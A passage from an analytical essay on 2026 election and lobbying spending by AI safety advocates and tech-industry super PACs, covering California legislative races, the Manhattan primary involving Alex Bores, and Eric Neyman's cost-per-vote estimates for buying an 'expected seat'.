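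The advocates therefore did more in the states than their election spending suggests, but even a generous allowance for state lobbying would leave most of their spending at the federal level. If all the safety groups together spent $10 million on state lobbying during the cycle, a figure invented for illustration, the Florida money would bring the state total to about $12 million, roughly a sixth of the combined $73 million.

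The timing also helps explain the split. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Newsom signed California's law that September, two months before Public First announced itself, so neither law could have depended on the group's election money. Advocates had found willing sponsors and won through lobbying and argument, so they had little reason to think they first needed to change who held office in those two states.

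### Why the election money went to Congress

The simplest explanation is that Leading the Future went there first. Public First launched to counter its influence, Sledge notes, and Guardrails Alliance has the same purpose, so they have to spend where it spends. The two networks put $50.7 million into primaries, including $21.3 million on the Bores race.

Fear of preemption was another reason to spend on federal races. Anthropic said in February that Public First Action would work with politicians who oppose overriding state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. Carson does not object to preemption in principle, and told CNBC that it would be "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Washington produced its own comprehensive approach. But Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said that overriding state laws was "going to be the foundation of anything we do". Outside the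 Bores race, Public First preferred Republicans, which fits a defensive strategy because Republicans controlled Congress and a few dissenters in the majority could help to stop a bill. The money for Bores fits that strategy less well, since the seat he sought was safely Democratic and it is far from clear that the Democrat who beat him would be any readier to override New York's law.

Supporting Bores makes more sense as a signal to other state legislators. Leading the Future attacked him largely because of the strict early version of the RAISE Act, and a politician considering a similar bill in another state could conclude that it would draw similar attacks. Carson answered that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards". If state legislators believed him, some of the money spent on a congressional race also protected state lawmaking. But Bores lost, so the promise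 may not have reassured them much.

Other sponsors of state laws were also moving to Congress. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, a Colorado legislator who helped write his state's AI law, both won House seats with Public First's support. Donors who wanted to back people with a record on AI safety could therefore support several of the best-known ones in federal races that year. The election also removed experienced sponsors from the state legislatures, so donors who care about state law would have to find or elect their successors.

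Donors' habits probably reinforced the choice. Many employees who give to safety candidates have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it will do the most good. Transformer found public discussions in those circles urging support for Bores and Wiener in particular. Giving to a few campaigns that others have already vetted and recommended takes much less work than researching candidates for a state assembly.

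State races also gave advocates fewer obvious openings, because candidates seldom differed clearly on AI. Florida was an exception, since the next governor would decide whether to revive DeSantis's bill. The industry did not wait for such openings, and Meta and Google set up a joint super PAC for California's legislative races with $10 million. Public First claims to have spent about as much as Leading the Future in federal races, but the advocates' known spending on state elections was perhaps a tenth of the industry's roughly $20 million.

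## What has it cost to influence a state legislative race?

State elections have a reputation for being cheap, and The Decoder wrote in its report on Meta's plans that the company's money could therefore go a long way. Meta's spending in Illinois and Texas fits that reputation, but California is an exception. In 2026, outside groups there spent $9.2 million to get one candidate through a primary for the Assembly, the lower house.

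### From a winning poll to third place or worse

Assembly District 67 covers parts of Los Angeles and Orange counties, and its incumbent had reached her term limit. Ada Briceño, co-president of a hotel workers' union, ran for the seat with endorsements from the California Democratic Party and Senator Bernie Sanders. In April her campaign's polling put her well ahead of Mark Pulido, a more business-friendly Democrat on the Cerritos city council. California puts all candidates on one primary ballot and sends the top two to the November election, whatever their party.

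The Los Angeles Times' *After Silicon Valley spending spree* reports that outside groups spent the $9.2 million between 9 April and the 2 June primary to promote Pulido and attack Briceño. Pulido's own campaign spent another $600,000. Briceño finished outside the top two, and Pulido later won the seat.

*Money Floods AD-67 Race* (Hews, 2026) lists spending on the race through 29 May. Grow California, a committee funded mainly by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen and the venture capitalist Tim Draper, spent the most, at more than $3.2 million. California Leads, the committee that Meta and Google set up for the state's legislative races, spent about $1.26 million. Airbnb spent nearly $1 million and the hotel industry nearly $900,000. Landlords, life sciences companies, the state Chamber of Commerce and Uber together spent about $1.3 million. On the other side, Briceño's union and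 two casino interests spent roughly $750,000.

This is the best evidence from 2026 that outside money changed the result of a state legislative race. Briceño has no doubt that it did. But the poll came from her own campaign, and campaigns tend to publicise favourable polls, so she may not have been as far ahead as she thought.

That doubt greatly affects the price. A useful measure is the cost per expected seat, which is the money needed to raise a candidate's chance of winning by one percentage point, multiplied by one hundred. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the $9.2 million raised Pulido's chance from 30 to 80 per cent. The cost per expected seat would then be $18.4 million. If it had instead raised his chance from 60 to 80 per cent, the cost would be $46 million.

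### Where the money won and where it lost

Two Democrats competed for an open seat in Senate District 26, in Los Angeles County. Outside groups spent about $9 million supporting Sara Hernandez, including $4.6 million from Grow California. They spent $450,000 supporting her more progressive opponent, Sarah Rascón. Hernandez won. Her 20-to-1 advantage in outside spending probably helped, but the Assembly speaker, Robert Rivas, had also endorsed her. She told voters during the campaign that she accepted no contributions from crypto, big tech or AI companies and had not approved the outside advertisements.

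In Assembly District 12, in Marin and Sonoma counties, Grow California's candidate lost even though the group spent millions to oppose his rival, Jackie Elward, a progressive Democrat who wanted moratoriums on "anything related to AI". The group backed Eric Lucan, also a Democrat, who led the June primary with 28.1 per cent. Elward reached the final round with 21.5 per cent, just 428 votes ahead of a Republican, according to returns published by criticalreport in *Democrats Annalisa Perea and Deborah Klein Lopez Frontrunners*. Lucan was trailing in the first counts after the November election, and CBS News' *North Bay's Jackie Elward to break barriers in historic California Legislature* confirms that Elward won.

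David McCuan, a political scientist at Sonoma State University, told the Los Angeles Times that the spending backfired. In his view, Grow California and committees of real estate and insurance agents made Elward better known by spending early and without coordination. He also thought that voters who disliked tech money held it against Lucan, even though Lucan disavowed it. He may be right, but about half of the primary voters had chosen neither finalist, and Elward may instead have won by appealing to more of them.

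Tech committees also lost two other expensive races. California Political Review's *Big Tech and Big Business are spending millions to block progressives* (2026), a reprint of an analysis by the news site CalMatters, ranked the Assembly District 68 race as the most expensive of the general election, at $5.6 million by mid-October. In District 47, Republican incumbent Greg Wallis had about six times as much campaign spending as his Democratic challenger but lost.

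| Race | Candidate backed by tech committees | Money for that candidate | Money for the opponent | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly 67, primary | Mark Pulido | $9.2 million from outside groups | About $750,000 from outside groups | Advanced, later won | Los Angeles Times; Hews |
| Senate 26 | Sara Hernandez | About $9 million from outside groups | $450,000 from outside groups | Won | Los Angeles Times |
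| Assembly 12 | Eric Lucan | Millions from Grow California, against Elward | No total available | Lost | Los Angeles Times; CBS News |
| Assembly 68 | David Penaloza | $2.7 million from Grow California and California Leads in the weeks before mid-October | $1.4 million from unions | Lost, 48.1 to 51.9 per cent in a late count | California Political Review; New Santa Ana's *Another win for the far left as Jessie Lopez defeats David Penaloza* |
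| Assembly 47 | Greg Wallis | $1.1 million from California Leads, among others | About $1.8 million from the Democratic Party after mid-September | Lost | California Political Review; Los Angeles Times |

The tech-backed candidates won the two races with almost no opposing spending. In District 68, the unions spent about half as much as the two tech committees, and the unions' candidate won by four points. Wallis was a Republican in a swing district in a strong year for Democrats, a disadvantage that money could not easily overcome. Five races are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that spending has the most effect when there is little organised opposition.

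### A market of about $137 million

Grow California spent $24 million on the 2026 legislative races and California Leads spent $17 million. According to the Los Angeles Times, the two groups accounted for 30 per cent of all independent expenditures on those races, which implies a total of about $137 million. California elects all 80 Assembly members and half of its 40 senators at each general election, so the average is nearly $1.4 million a seat. Most seats are safe for one party and attract much less than that, while contested seats attract far more.

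Even a large AI safety group would be a mid-sized spender in this market. Public First's claimed spending on the midterms totals more than $63 million, which is less than half of the market.

Meta's own California committee, which is separate from California Leads, spent only $2.6 million on five Democratic campaigns, about 15 per cent of the money it kept after refunds. Most of the $2.6 million supported Scott Sakakihara, a former executive at the data company Palantir, who won a Senate seat. The committee also supported Andrae Gonzalez and Annalisa Perea, who won Assembly seats. Meta had also given the California Democratic Party $150,000 in August 2025, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026), and the party later endorsed Briceño.

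Grow California's candidates advanced from the primary in eight legislative contests, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Silicon Valley Donors Poured $194M Into California Politics*. Two of the committee's candidates were trailing after the November election, so about six probably won. The tech donors' most visible candidates did badly in the primary, and two days after it Smith (2026), in *Tech Bet Big on California — and Voters Shrugged*, called Big Tech the clear loser.

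The contrast favours spending on legislative races. A committee backing one unsuccessful high-profile candidate, a mayor, raised more than $27 million, which is more than Grow California spent on all its legislative races. The Los Angeles Times counted at least nine business-backed Democrats on their way to Sacramento after Silicon Valley companies and investors had spent at least $50 million. That is about $5.6 million per winner, an average that includes spending on candidates who lost. Some of the nine would have won without the money.

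### Why California is dear

A California state senator represents more people than the average US House member. In the 2020 census, California had about 988,000 people per state Senate seat, while the national average was about 761,000 per US House seat.

| State | People per state Senate seat | People per seat in the lower house |
|---|---|---|
| California | 988,000 | 494,000 |
| Texas | 940,000 | 194,000 |
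| New York | 321,000 | 135,000 |
| Illinois | 217,000 | 109,000 |
| Utah | 113,000 | 44,000 |

A California Assembly campaign has to reach over eleven times as many people as a Utah House campaign. Assembly District 12 has 315,931 registered voters, according to the California Secretary of State's *State Assembly District 12* (2026). Television advertising is also expensive around Los Angeles because stations broadcast to the whole metropolitan area, and most of their viewers live outside any one district.

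District population cannot fully explain the spending, though. Senate District 26 has about twice as many people as Assembly District 67, yet the favoured candidates attracted similar sums. Texas Senate districts have almost as many people as California's, but none of Meta's spending in Texas approached $9 million.

The top-two primary adds to the cost because two Democrats can face each other again in November in a safely Democratic district, so donors may have to pay for two serious campaigns. These contests matter to nearly every organised interest in the state. Democrats hold such a large majority that many disputes over rents, wages, oil and policing depend on which kind of Democrat holds the seat.

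Special interests had made California's legislative races expensive before Meta and Google started their committee. In 2024, outside groups spent more than $20 million on four contests between Democrats in Los Angeles, including more than $7 million on one state Senate race, according to the Los Angeles Times' *These special interests are spending big* (2024). One of those groups, an oil industry committee, had raised more than $11 million.

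Candidates' own budgets are much smaller. CalMatters' *Direct Contributions to Candidates* (2026) shows that by 24 April, Lucan had raised $392,000 in District 12 and Elward $254,000, while no outside group had reported spending there. A hundred donors each giving the $5,900 maximum for the primary could have provided $590,000, more than twice what Elward had raised. Anthropic employees had given $186,000 to Alex Bores's campaign for Congress by the end of March, which equals nearly three-quarters of Elward's total.

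Early gifts to a candidate can therefore be large relative to the campaign's budget, even in the most expensive state. But outside advertising can overwhelm a campaign later, as it did Briceño's, so a donor who gives early also needs a plan for the last part of the campaign.

### Illinois and Texas

Meta spent far less on each race in Illinois. Its Democratic committee there, Making Our Tomorrow, put about $750,000 into four legislative primaries in March 2026, or nearly $190,000 a race. IPM Newsroom's *Super PAC scorecard* reports that only one of the committee's four candidates, Paul Kendrick, won. He took the nomination for a Chicago seat.

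One of the losers, sitting state representative Jamie Andrade, was beaten by Miguel Alvelo Rivera, a community organiser whom United Working Families' *Statement on the 2026 Primary Election Results* (2026) lists as the nominee for House District 40. The People's Lobby, which had endorsed Alvelo Rivera, described Andrade as "dramatically better-funded". It had good reason to stress the odds against its own candidate, but the result shows that incumbency and Meta's money together were not enough to win this race.

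Meta spent nearly $190,000 a race, which may also have lifted the state's contribution caps in some of these contests. That would have helped the candidates Meta opposed.

Adjusting for population removes much of the difference between Illinois and California. California Leads spent about $2.50 per resident of District 67, and Meta's Illinois committee spent about $1.70 per resident, if all four of its races were for House seats. All the groups on Pulido's side together spent nearly $19 per resident. The individual technology committees therefore spent at broadly similar rates in the two states, and most of the remaining gap came from the other interests that joined California Leads.

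In Texas, a Meta-funded committee spent more than $1.2 million across the state-level primaries, including races for the legislature and for comptroller, the state's chief financial officer, according to the Texas Tribune. California Leads spent about the same amount on Pulido alone. The Texas total isn't broken down by race, so it can't be used to work out the cost of influencing a single legislative race.

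Meta's interest in Texas may have had more to do with its data centres than with the safety of AI models. The leaders of both legislative chambers have made data centres a priority for the 2027 session because of concerns about water and power.

### Utah, and the missing case of New York

Doug Fiefia's victory in Utah is the clearest success for a legislator known for an AI safety bill. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that he beat Dan McCay, a sitting state senator, by 69.5 to 30.5 per cent in the June 2026 Republican primary, four months after the White House opposed the bill. He will represent Senate District 18.

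Broadband Breakfast gives only the votes, so it is unclear what the two sides spent, and the cost of the race cannot be compared with that of the others. It was probably much cheaper than any of the California contests, because a Utah Senate district has less than a quarter of the population of a California Assembly district and only some of those people vote in a Republican primary. With so few voters, a candidate can meet a good share of them in person.

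Money is unlikely to have decided a race with a 39-point margin. Fiefia had other things to run on, including a law that lets people move their data between social media services, and voters may simply have wanted to replace McCay. Still, he easily won a Republican primary after sponsoring a strict AI bill that a Republican White House opposed. For a legislator in another conservative state who fears that such a bill would hurt them politically, his win may be more reassuring than a promise of super PAC money.

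New York has one of the country's main AI safety laws, but its 2026 legislative races offer no comparable test. New York is not among the eight states that Jenkins says received most of the AI money in state races by August, and the big fight over Bores was for a seat in Congress.

Scaling the other states' figures by population gives a rough range for a New York Assembly seat, though both ends are guesses until somebody tries. A race would cost about $230,000 at the rate Meta's committee spent in Illinois, and about $2.5 million at the rate all the groups on Pulido's side spent in District 67. The lower figure is more likely if nobody responds to the donor's spending, and the higher one if the race draws in the city's landlords, unions and business groups.

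### What the prices leave out

Some of this money, like much of Leading the Future's, probably went to people who would have won anyway. Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas at Austin, told the Texas Tribune that AI groups were looking for "kindred spirits" rather than trying to convert opponents. He was discussing races for Congress, but donors to state legislative candidates have the same reasons to back a friendly favourite. Wallis, by contrast, attracted money partly because he was in danger of losing, so his defeat makes the spending look less effective than it may have been.

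The totals also combine donors who wanted different things. In District 67, Meta and Google's committee paid for about a seventh of the spending on Pulido's side. Jodi Balma, a political scientist at Fullerton College, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Billionaires and Big Tech fuel an influx of cash* (2026) that Briceño's corporate opponents feared the pro-union laws she might write. Briceño listed her opposition to job losses caused by AI among the reasons for the attacks, along with hotel workers' pay and the regulation of short-term rentals.

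Even Google's money is hard to separate from other donors'. Besides California Leads, Google helped to fund a network of committees that spent at least $6 million on Republican legislative candidates, and AT&T and oil and gas companies were major funders of that network. Grow California has no clear position on AI. Its strategist says it does not push any particular issue, and Larsen has called for a halt to new data centres in the state until there are more regulations on AI. His committee still spent heavily against Elward, whose views on that subject were fairly close to his.

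For a safety donor, other groups' interests in a race can matter more than the size of the district. A donor who wanted Briceño to win would have had to counter spending by hotels, landlords and Airbnb as well as Meta and Google. The same donor could have bought much more influence in a race where those groups had no strong preference. A friendly candidate whose allies already plan to spend may need only a small contribution, but that contribution is less likely to decide the race.

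Most of the advertisements did not mention AI, so the results are weak evidence of what voters think of it. The attacks on Briceño called her soft on crime and criticised her role as a union president. In the Illinois primaries for Congress, the AI and crypto groups mostly promised to fight Trump and defend liberal policies, according to AP's *Cryptocurrency and AI industries tested their influence in Illinois* (2026). The voters who elected Pulido were not voting against AI regulation, and it is unclear whether those who elected Elward were voting for a moratorium.

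Critics tried to make the spending itself an issue. TechEquity Action, the political arm of a Bay Area group that wants stricter regulation of technology companies, ran a $1 million advertising campaign across California to show voters where tech money was going. The Los Angeles Times found that the backlash against billionaires' spending had generally not carried over to legislative races, although McCuan believes it did in District 12. A million dollars is also very little for a statewide campaign in a $137 million market.

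No AI safety group appears among the main spenders in any of these contests, so the prices come from business groups buying general goodwill, often from candidates with no record on AI. Shaun Bowler, a political scientist at the University of California, Riverside, expects the money to strongly influence how the new members vote, but points out that "one billionaire isn't the same as 100,000 votes". A safety group might need to spend less to get a vote for a popular AI bill, since most legislators already have their own reasons to support it.

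## How does the price of a seat in Congress compare?

A House primary can cost an AI safety donor more than the most expensive state legislative race in California, or far less. The price depends heavily on who else wants the seat, and many wealthy people wanted the one in Manhattan in 2026.

### The fight over Alex Bores

New York's 12th congressional district covers the middle of Manhattan and is so Democratic that the winner of the primary is almost certain to go to Congress. Jerrold Nadler, who was retiring after 34 years in the House, and Governor Kathy Hochul both endorsed Micah Lasher, a state assemblymember who had once worked for Nadler. Bores, also an assemblymember, was an underdog from the start. His other rivals included Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy, and George Conway, a former Republican known for his criticism of Trump.

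Leading the Future declared Bores its top target in November 2025. Eric Neyman, who writes about political donations and urged people concerned about AI to give to Bores, argued in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (2026) that Bores would probably lose anyway, so Leading the Future could take credit for his defeat and frighten other politicians. Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, had used the same tactic against Katie Porter in California's 2024 Senate race. Neyman's contacts in Washington told him the tactic was working and that members of Congress were being advised to avoid AI safety positions.

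Bores's opponents started spending first, but by June his supporters had spent more. The figures for 17 June come from Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi's *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (2026).

| Date | Against Bores | For Bores | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early March 2026 | $1.95 million | $0.6 million | Transformer |
| Early June | $4.17 million | $5.5 million | Transformer |
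| 17 June | $7.6 million | Over $10 million, plus a $3.5 million pledge | Brown and colleagues |
| Final | $8 million | About $17 million to $19 million | NDTV Profit; other reports combined |

Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* describes how each network gave reporters a poll favourable to its side in March. Public First's poll showed Bores narrowly ahead with 20 per cent. Leading the Future's showed him at 11 per cent, well behind Schlossberg, and Lasher at 6 per cent. Lasher won on 23 June with 39 per cent to Bores's 35 per cent, with most of the vote counted, and Schlossberg came third with 10 per cent, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026).

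### Thirteen million dollars or fifteen

Reports differ on how much Public First spent for Bores. Citation Needed counted $13.2 million in mid-2026, while NDTV Profit reported $15 million after the November election. No published account explains the gap, but the larger figure may include allied committees. The super PAC Dream NYC had spent $581,549 supporting Bores by early June. Jorge Badillo signed both its June 2026 report and the filings of Jobs and Democracy PAC, Public First's Democratic arm. The shared signature is weak evidence of a link, since one treasurer can serve unrelated committees, and Dream NYC's spending would account for less than a third of the gap.

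Public First may also have paid for work in Manhattan that does not appear under its name. Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC* reports that it did this in Colorado by giving $2 million to Latino Victory Fund, which then advertised for Manny Rutinel. Nobody has reported a similar arrangement in Manhattan.

Chris Larsen, one of Grow California's main funders and an investor in Anthropic, pledged another $3.5 million for Bores. Guardrails Alliance added $285,000. If Larsen paid his pledge in full, these sums and Public First's money total about $17 million on the lower figure and $19 million on the higher one.

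The total for the whole race is also uncertain. Our Town Downtown's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Dem Nomination in Crowded Race* put all super PAC spending at $27 million. That equals Leading the Future's $8 million plus the $19 million for Bores, so it cannot also include the $10 million that former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent to help Lasher. Adding Bloomberg's money would bring outside spending to about $37 million. Yet three weeks after the New York vote, WVXU's *A record-shattering $37M was spent on Kentucky's Massie-Gallrein race* (2026) still called the Kentucky race by far the most expensive House primary ever, at $37 million including spending by the candidates' own campaigns. The New York figures may therefore count some money twice or include pledges that donors did not fulfil.

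### What the money did

On the higher figures, the money for Bores ($19 million) roughly matched the combined spending of Leading the Future and Bloomberg ($18 million), and Lasher also had the endorsements. The Kentucky race was similar. Representative Thomas Massie and his allies spent more than $18 million, only slightly less than the other side, and he lost by ten points to a challenger backed by Trump. When both sides can raise this much, most of each side's money may only offset the other's.

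Neyman thought the attacks had helped Bores by bringing him favourable national coverage and making AI a central issue in his campaign. He raised his estimate of Bores's chance of winning from 20 per cent in October 2025 to 30 per cent in April 2026, in line with prediction markets. As a supporter, Neyman had some reason to prefer this explanation, but Bores, whom both AI networks had made famous, did finish well ahead of a member of the Kennedy family.

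Much of the help came late. Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed on 10 June, put its total for the district at $3.9 million. If the final figure was $13.2 million, about $9 million was spent in the last two weeks, after many voters had seen months of advertising.

The district was less expensive in the 2022 election cycle, when outside groups spent a total of $505,836 there, according to ProPublica's *New York's 12th District House Race*.

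### A narrow win in North Carolina and a surprise loss in South Carolina

Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, one of Public First's top beneficiaries, narrowly won a Democratic primary against a progressive challenger in March 2026. Public First probably spent about $1.6 million on her. It cannot have spent much more than $2.4 million on her by the middle of the year, because Citation Needed reported that total for all the Democrats Public First supported besides Bores.

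Even a modest sum could have decided a contest that close, although Foushee also had the advantages of an incumbent. She co-chairs the House Democratic Commission on AI, so her supporters were protecting influence she already had. After the November election she promised to regulate AI chatbots and to demand federal transparency and technical standards. But the challenger might also have voted for strict AI rules, in which case the money did more to protect Foushee's role on the commission than to add a vote for those rules.

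Leading the Future spent about $4.1 million on Darline Graham's losing Senate campaign in South Carolina, or about 80 cents for each of the state's roughly five million residents. Other Republicans lost despite much larger spending on their behalf. According to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026), the party's main Senate super PAC had spent $345.1 million in races called by mid-November, with only 3 per cent of it going to the winning side. Its Democratic counterpart had spent $281.5 million in those races, all of it on the winning side.

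Votes are also harder to win in general elections, because most people vote for their usual party whatever they see on television. In the online discussion of Neyman's work, one guess was that an extra vote costs about $2,500 in a close general election and $100 to $300 in a primary. At $2,500 each, $4.1 million would win about 1,600 votes across South Carolina. Foushee's $1.6 million would win 16,000 votes at $100 each, or more than 5,000 at $300.

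### Neyman's estimate for Bores

In October 2025, on the day Bores entered the race, Neyman published an estimate of how much a donation would raise his chance of winning. He reasoned that an extra vote changes the result only if Bores would otherwise lose by a very small margin. The estimate therefore depended on the chance of such a narrow loss and the cost of enough votes to reverse it.

For a rough estimate, Neyman assumed that the gap between the top two candidates was equally likely to be anywhere from zero to 30 percentage points, which makes the chance of a gap under one point 1 in 30. Bores was one of three main candidates at the time, so Neyman gave him a two-thirds chance of finishing in the top two. If Bores did so in a race that close, he was as likely to be just behind as just ahead.

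1/30 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/90, or about 1.1 per cent

He then ran a more detailed simulation, based on his guesses about each candidate's share of the vote, which raised the estimated chance of Bores losing by less than one percentage point to 1.45 per cent. Recent primaries in the district had drawn about 90,000 voters, so 1,000 votes was slightly more than one percentage point. That gave Bores an estimated 1.6 per cent chance of losing by fewer than 1,000 votes.

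Neyman started with a rule of thumb that a vote costs $100 in primaries that get little media attention. He tripled that to $300 because Manhattan advertising is expensive and he expected all the campaigns to be well funded. At that price, 1,000 votes cost $300,000 and raise the chance of winning by 1.6 percentage points.

$300,000 ÷ 1.6 = $187,500 per percentage point

Neyman reduced the value of a donation by 10 per cent because the industry's super PAC might spend more against Bores the more Bores raised. That raised the price to about $208,000 a point. He also gave early donations more weight because they show unions and other politicians that a candidate is serious, which brings endorsements and can keep rivals out of the race. He counted a dollar given on launch day as worth two and a half dollars given in 2026, which cut the price to about $83,000 a point. He rounded this to $85,000.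 A dollar given later in 2025 counted double, at about $105,000 a point.

At $85,000 per percentage point of win probability, an expected seat costs $8.5 million. Neyman's estimate applies only to small additional gifts, so it does not imply that $8.5 million would guarantee a win. Opportunities to buy influence this cheaply were also limited. Even 100 donors giving the $7,000 maximum on launch day would have raised the candidate's chance of winning by only about eight percentage points.

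In hindsight, Neyman's estimate looks worst on how Leading the Future would react. He expected it to spend roughly $2 million if it got involved, a quarter of what it eventually spent. He did not foresee that its attacks would bring in even more money on Bores's side.

By April 2026 Neyman thought that a $3,500 gift would win only about five votes, or $700 a vote, because so much money had already gone into the race. He now thought a narrow result was about one and a half times as likely, which made each vote more valuable, but that a dollar bought only about two-fifths as many votes. Before the other adjustments, these two changes raise the price from $187,500 to about $312,000 a point, or $31 million per expected seat.

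The last $9 million probably cost more than $700 per vote. At $700, it would have won about 13,000 votes, or 14 per cent of a 90,000-vote primary, and Bores would have received about 21 per cent without it. That is possible, but it is at least as likely that the late advertising persuaded far fewer people or only offset the attacks on him.

### How firm is the price of a vote?

Michael Dickens, who also writes about how to compare donations, rebuilt Neyman's estimate using ranges of plausible values for most inputs. He thought the structure was sound and disagreed with few of the numbers, although he suspected that opponents would respond more strongly than Neyman had assumed. He gave a 50 per cent chance that one percentage point would cost between $36,000 and $380,000. The equivalent range from Neyman's figures, for money given in 2025 after launch day, was about $49,000 to $210,000.

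Nearly all of the extra uncertainty came from the price of a vote, for which Dickens's upper estimate was ten times his lower one. In a 15-minute search, he found campaign spending studies by Gerber (2004), Bombardini and Trebbi (2007), and Le and colleagues (2024). Based on these, he considered $100 reasonable for an average election and $300 for New York. However, at least one of the studies covered general elections, where he expected votes to cost more than in primaries. He thought another five to ten hours of reading would improve the estimate more than any other work on it.

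The price also depends on turnout, because a given number of votes is a smaller share of a larger electorate. Dickens noted that about 17,000 people voted in the district's primary in 2016 and 45,000 in 2018, before turnout settled at around 90,000 from 2020 onwards. A donor who misjudges turnout could be wrong about the price by a factor of two or more.

Results from other races do not show how much a seat costs. PaidForPolitics calculates that 54 per cent of the $777.4 million that outside groups spent in the 2026 congressional primaries supported the eventual nominee or attacked a loser. The side with more outside money won 230 of 332 two-candidate contests, or 69 per cent. Both figures overstate the effect of money to the extent that donors back favourites. By contrast, super PACs spent $46 million on New York City's 2025 primaries and mostly failed, according to the watchdog group Citizens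 Union's *How Big Money Lost and Small Donors Won* (2025).

### A formula for both levels

Neyman's rough version generalizes to a formula for any primary. Let c be the cost of an extra vote, V the number of voters, and p the chance that the candidate finishes in the top two. Suppose a donor pays for n extra votes.

Those votes equal 100n/V percentage points. If the gap between the top two candidates is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to 30 points, the chance that it is smaller than 100n/V points is 100n/V ÷ 30. For the votes to change the result, the candidate must also be in second place without them.

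chance of changing the result = p × (100n/V ÷ 30) × 1/2 = pn ÷ 0.6V

The votes cost cn dollars. Dividing the cost by the chance removes n.

cost per expected seat = 0.6 × c × V ÷ p

For the Manhattan primary, assuming $300 a vote, 90,000 voters and a two-thirds chance of finishing in the top two, the price of a seat is $24.3 million. This is higher than the $18.75 million implied by Neyman's $187,500 per percentage point because it uses his rough estimate of the chance of a close result instead of his simulation. It also leaves out the bonus for early money and the discount for opponents' response.

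In a hypothetical state legislative primary with two candidates, 30,000 voters and a cost of $100 per vote, the cost per expected seat would be $1.8 million. The Manhattan seat costs 13.5 times as much, but only part of that difference comes from its being in Congress. The larger electorate multiplies the price by 3, the higher cost per vote by another 3, and the crowded field by 1.5. A two-candidate House primary with 60,000 voters and the same $100 cost per vote would cost $3.6 million, twice the state figure.

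The 0.6 in the formula comes from the 30-point range. If a donor has good reason to expect a gap of no more than ten points, that number falls to 0.2, and the price of the Manhattan seat drops to $8.1 million. A reliable poll showing a close race can therefore save a donor more than switching between federal and state races.

### California again, and the size of the chamber

The state advantage disappears in a large California district. Suppose 200,000 of the roughly 316,000 registered voters in Assembly District 12 vote in a November general election between two Democrats. The cost per expected seat is $12 million at $100 a vote and $36 million at the Manhattan price of $300. The lower figure assumes that persuading voters to choose between two Democrats costs no more in November than in a quiet primary, which may be too optimistic.

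One seat is also a larger share of the New York or California Assembly than of the U.S. House. It is about 0.23 per cent of the House (435 members), 0.67 per cent of the New York Assembly (150 members) and 1.25 per cent of the California Assembly (80 members).

| Invented example, except where noted | Cost per vote | Voters | Chance of top two | Cost per expected seat | Cost per 1% of the chamber |
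|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US House, Neyman's inputs for Manhattan | $300 | 90,000 | 2/3 | $24.3 million | $105.7 million |
| US House, quieter primary | $100 | 60,000 | 1 | $3.6 million | $15.7 million |
| New York Assembly primary | $100 | 30,000 | 1 | $1.8 million | $2.7 million |
| California Assembly final, cheap votes | $100 | 200,000 | 1 | $12 million | $9.6 million |
| California Assembly final, expensive votes | $300 | 200,000 | 1 | $36 million | $28.8 million |

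By this measure, New York's legislature is the cheapest, at about a sixth of the price of the House even in the example with a quiet primary. The California Assembly costs less than that House example if votes are cheap and nearly twice as much if they are expensive.

### A share of seats is not a share of influence

These figures don't account for differences in power between members. One extra supporter changes the outcome of a vote only when the count is close. A donor could help elect several rank-and-file legislators in Albany and still see the chamber leaders block every AI bill, and extra supporters in the House don't help a bill get 60 votes in the Senate.

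An individual member's influence can also extend far beyond a single vote. Bores held one of 150 Assembly seats when he sponsored the RAISE Act. Neyman credited the law's passage partly to political capital that Bores had built with legislative leaders. In Congress, Neyman expected Bores to become the Democrats' leading expert on AI safety. He thought a member who made the issue a priority might plausibly get $1 billion for it into an enormous federal spending bill. Neyman attributed about half of Bores's expected value to what Bores might do outside Congress, such as running a federal department. He gave Bores a 4 per cent chance of reaching the Senate and the same chance of a cabinet-level post.

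These are a supporter's guesses. A state seat can also lead to higher office, as it did for Wiener and Rutinel. Funding a promising state legislator may therefore be a cheap way to support a future member of Congress, although most state legislators never reach Congress.

The price of a seat also doesn't reflect who would otherwise hold it. If Lasher votes on AI as Bores would have, the $17 million to $19 million spent for Bores was mainly an attempt to put a specialist in the House.

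## What does it cost to move a bill or a federal agency?

Paying for lobbying doesn't carry the risk of backing a losing candidate, and it costs much less than a contested House primary. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $3.1 million on federal lobbying in 2025. That is less than a fifth of what supporters spent trying to get Alex Bores into Congress.

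### What the companies spend

Meta spends far more on federal lobbying than the AI labs do. It spent a record $26.29 million in 2025, compared with $16.62 million for Google's parent company, Alphabet, and $2.99 million for OpenAI, according to Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*. Andreessen Horowitz spent $1.44 million in the first half of that year, based on the sum of quarterly figures in Axios (2025), and some of that lobbying was about cryptocurrency.

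Meta's lobbying spending levelled off in 2026 while the AI labs' kept rising. Meta spent $7.1 million in the first quarter (Fortune, 2026), $5.99 million in the second, and $5.9 million in the third, the last figure from *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Its nine-month total of $19 million is slightly less than it spent in the same months of 2025. Anthropic spent $5.64 million in the first nine months of 2026, over 80 per cent more than in all of 2025. OpenAI spent $2.22 million in the first half (PYMNTS, *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC*, 2026) and $1.53 million in the third quarter (Infobae, *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington*, 2026).

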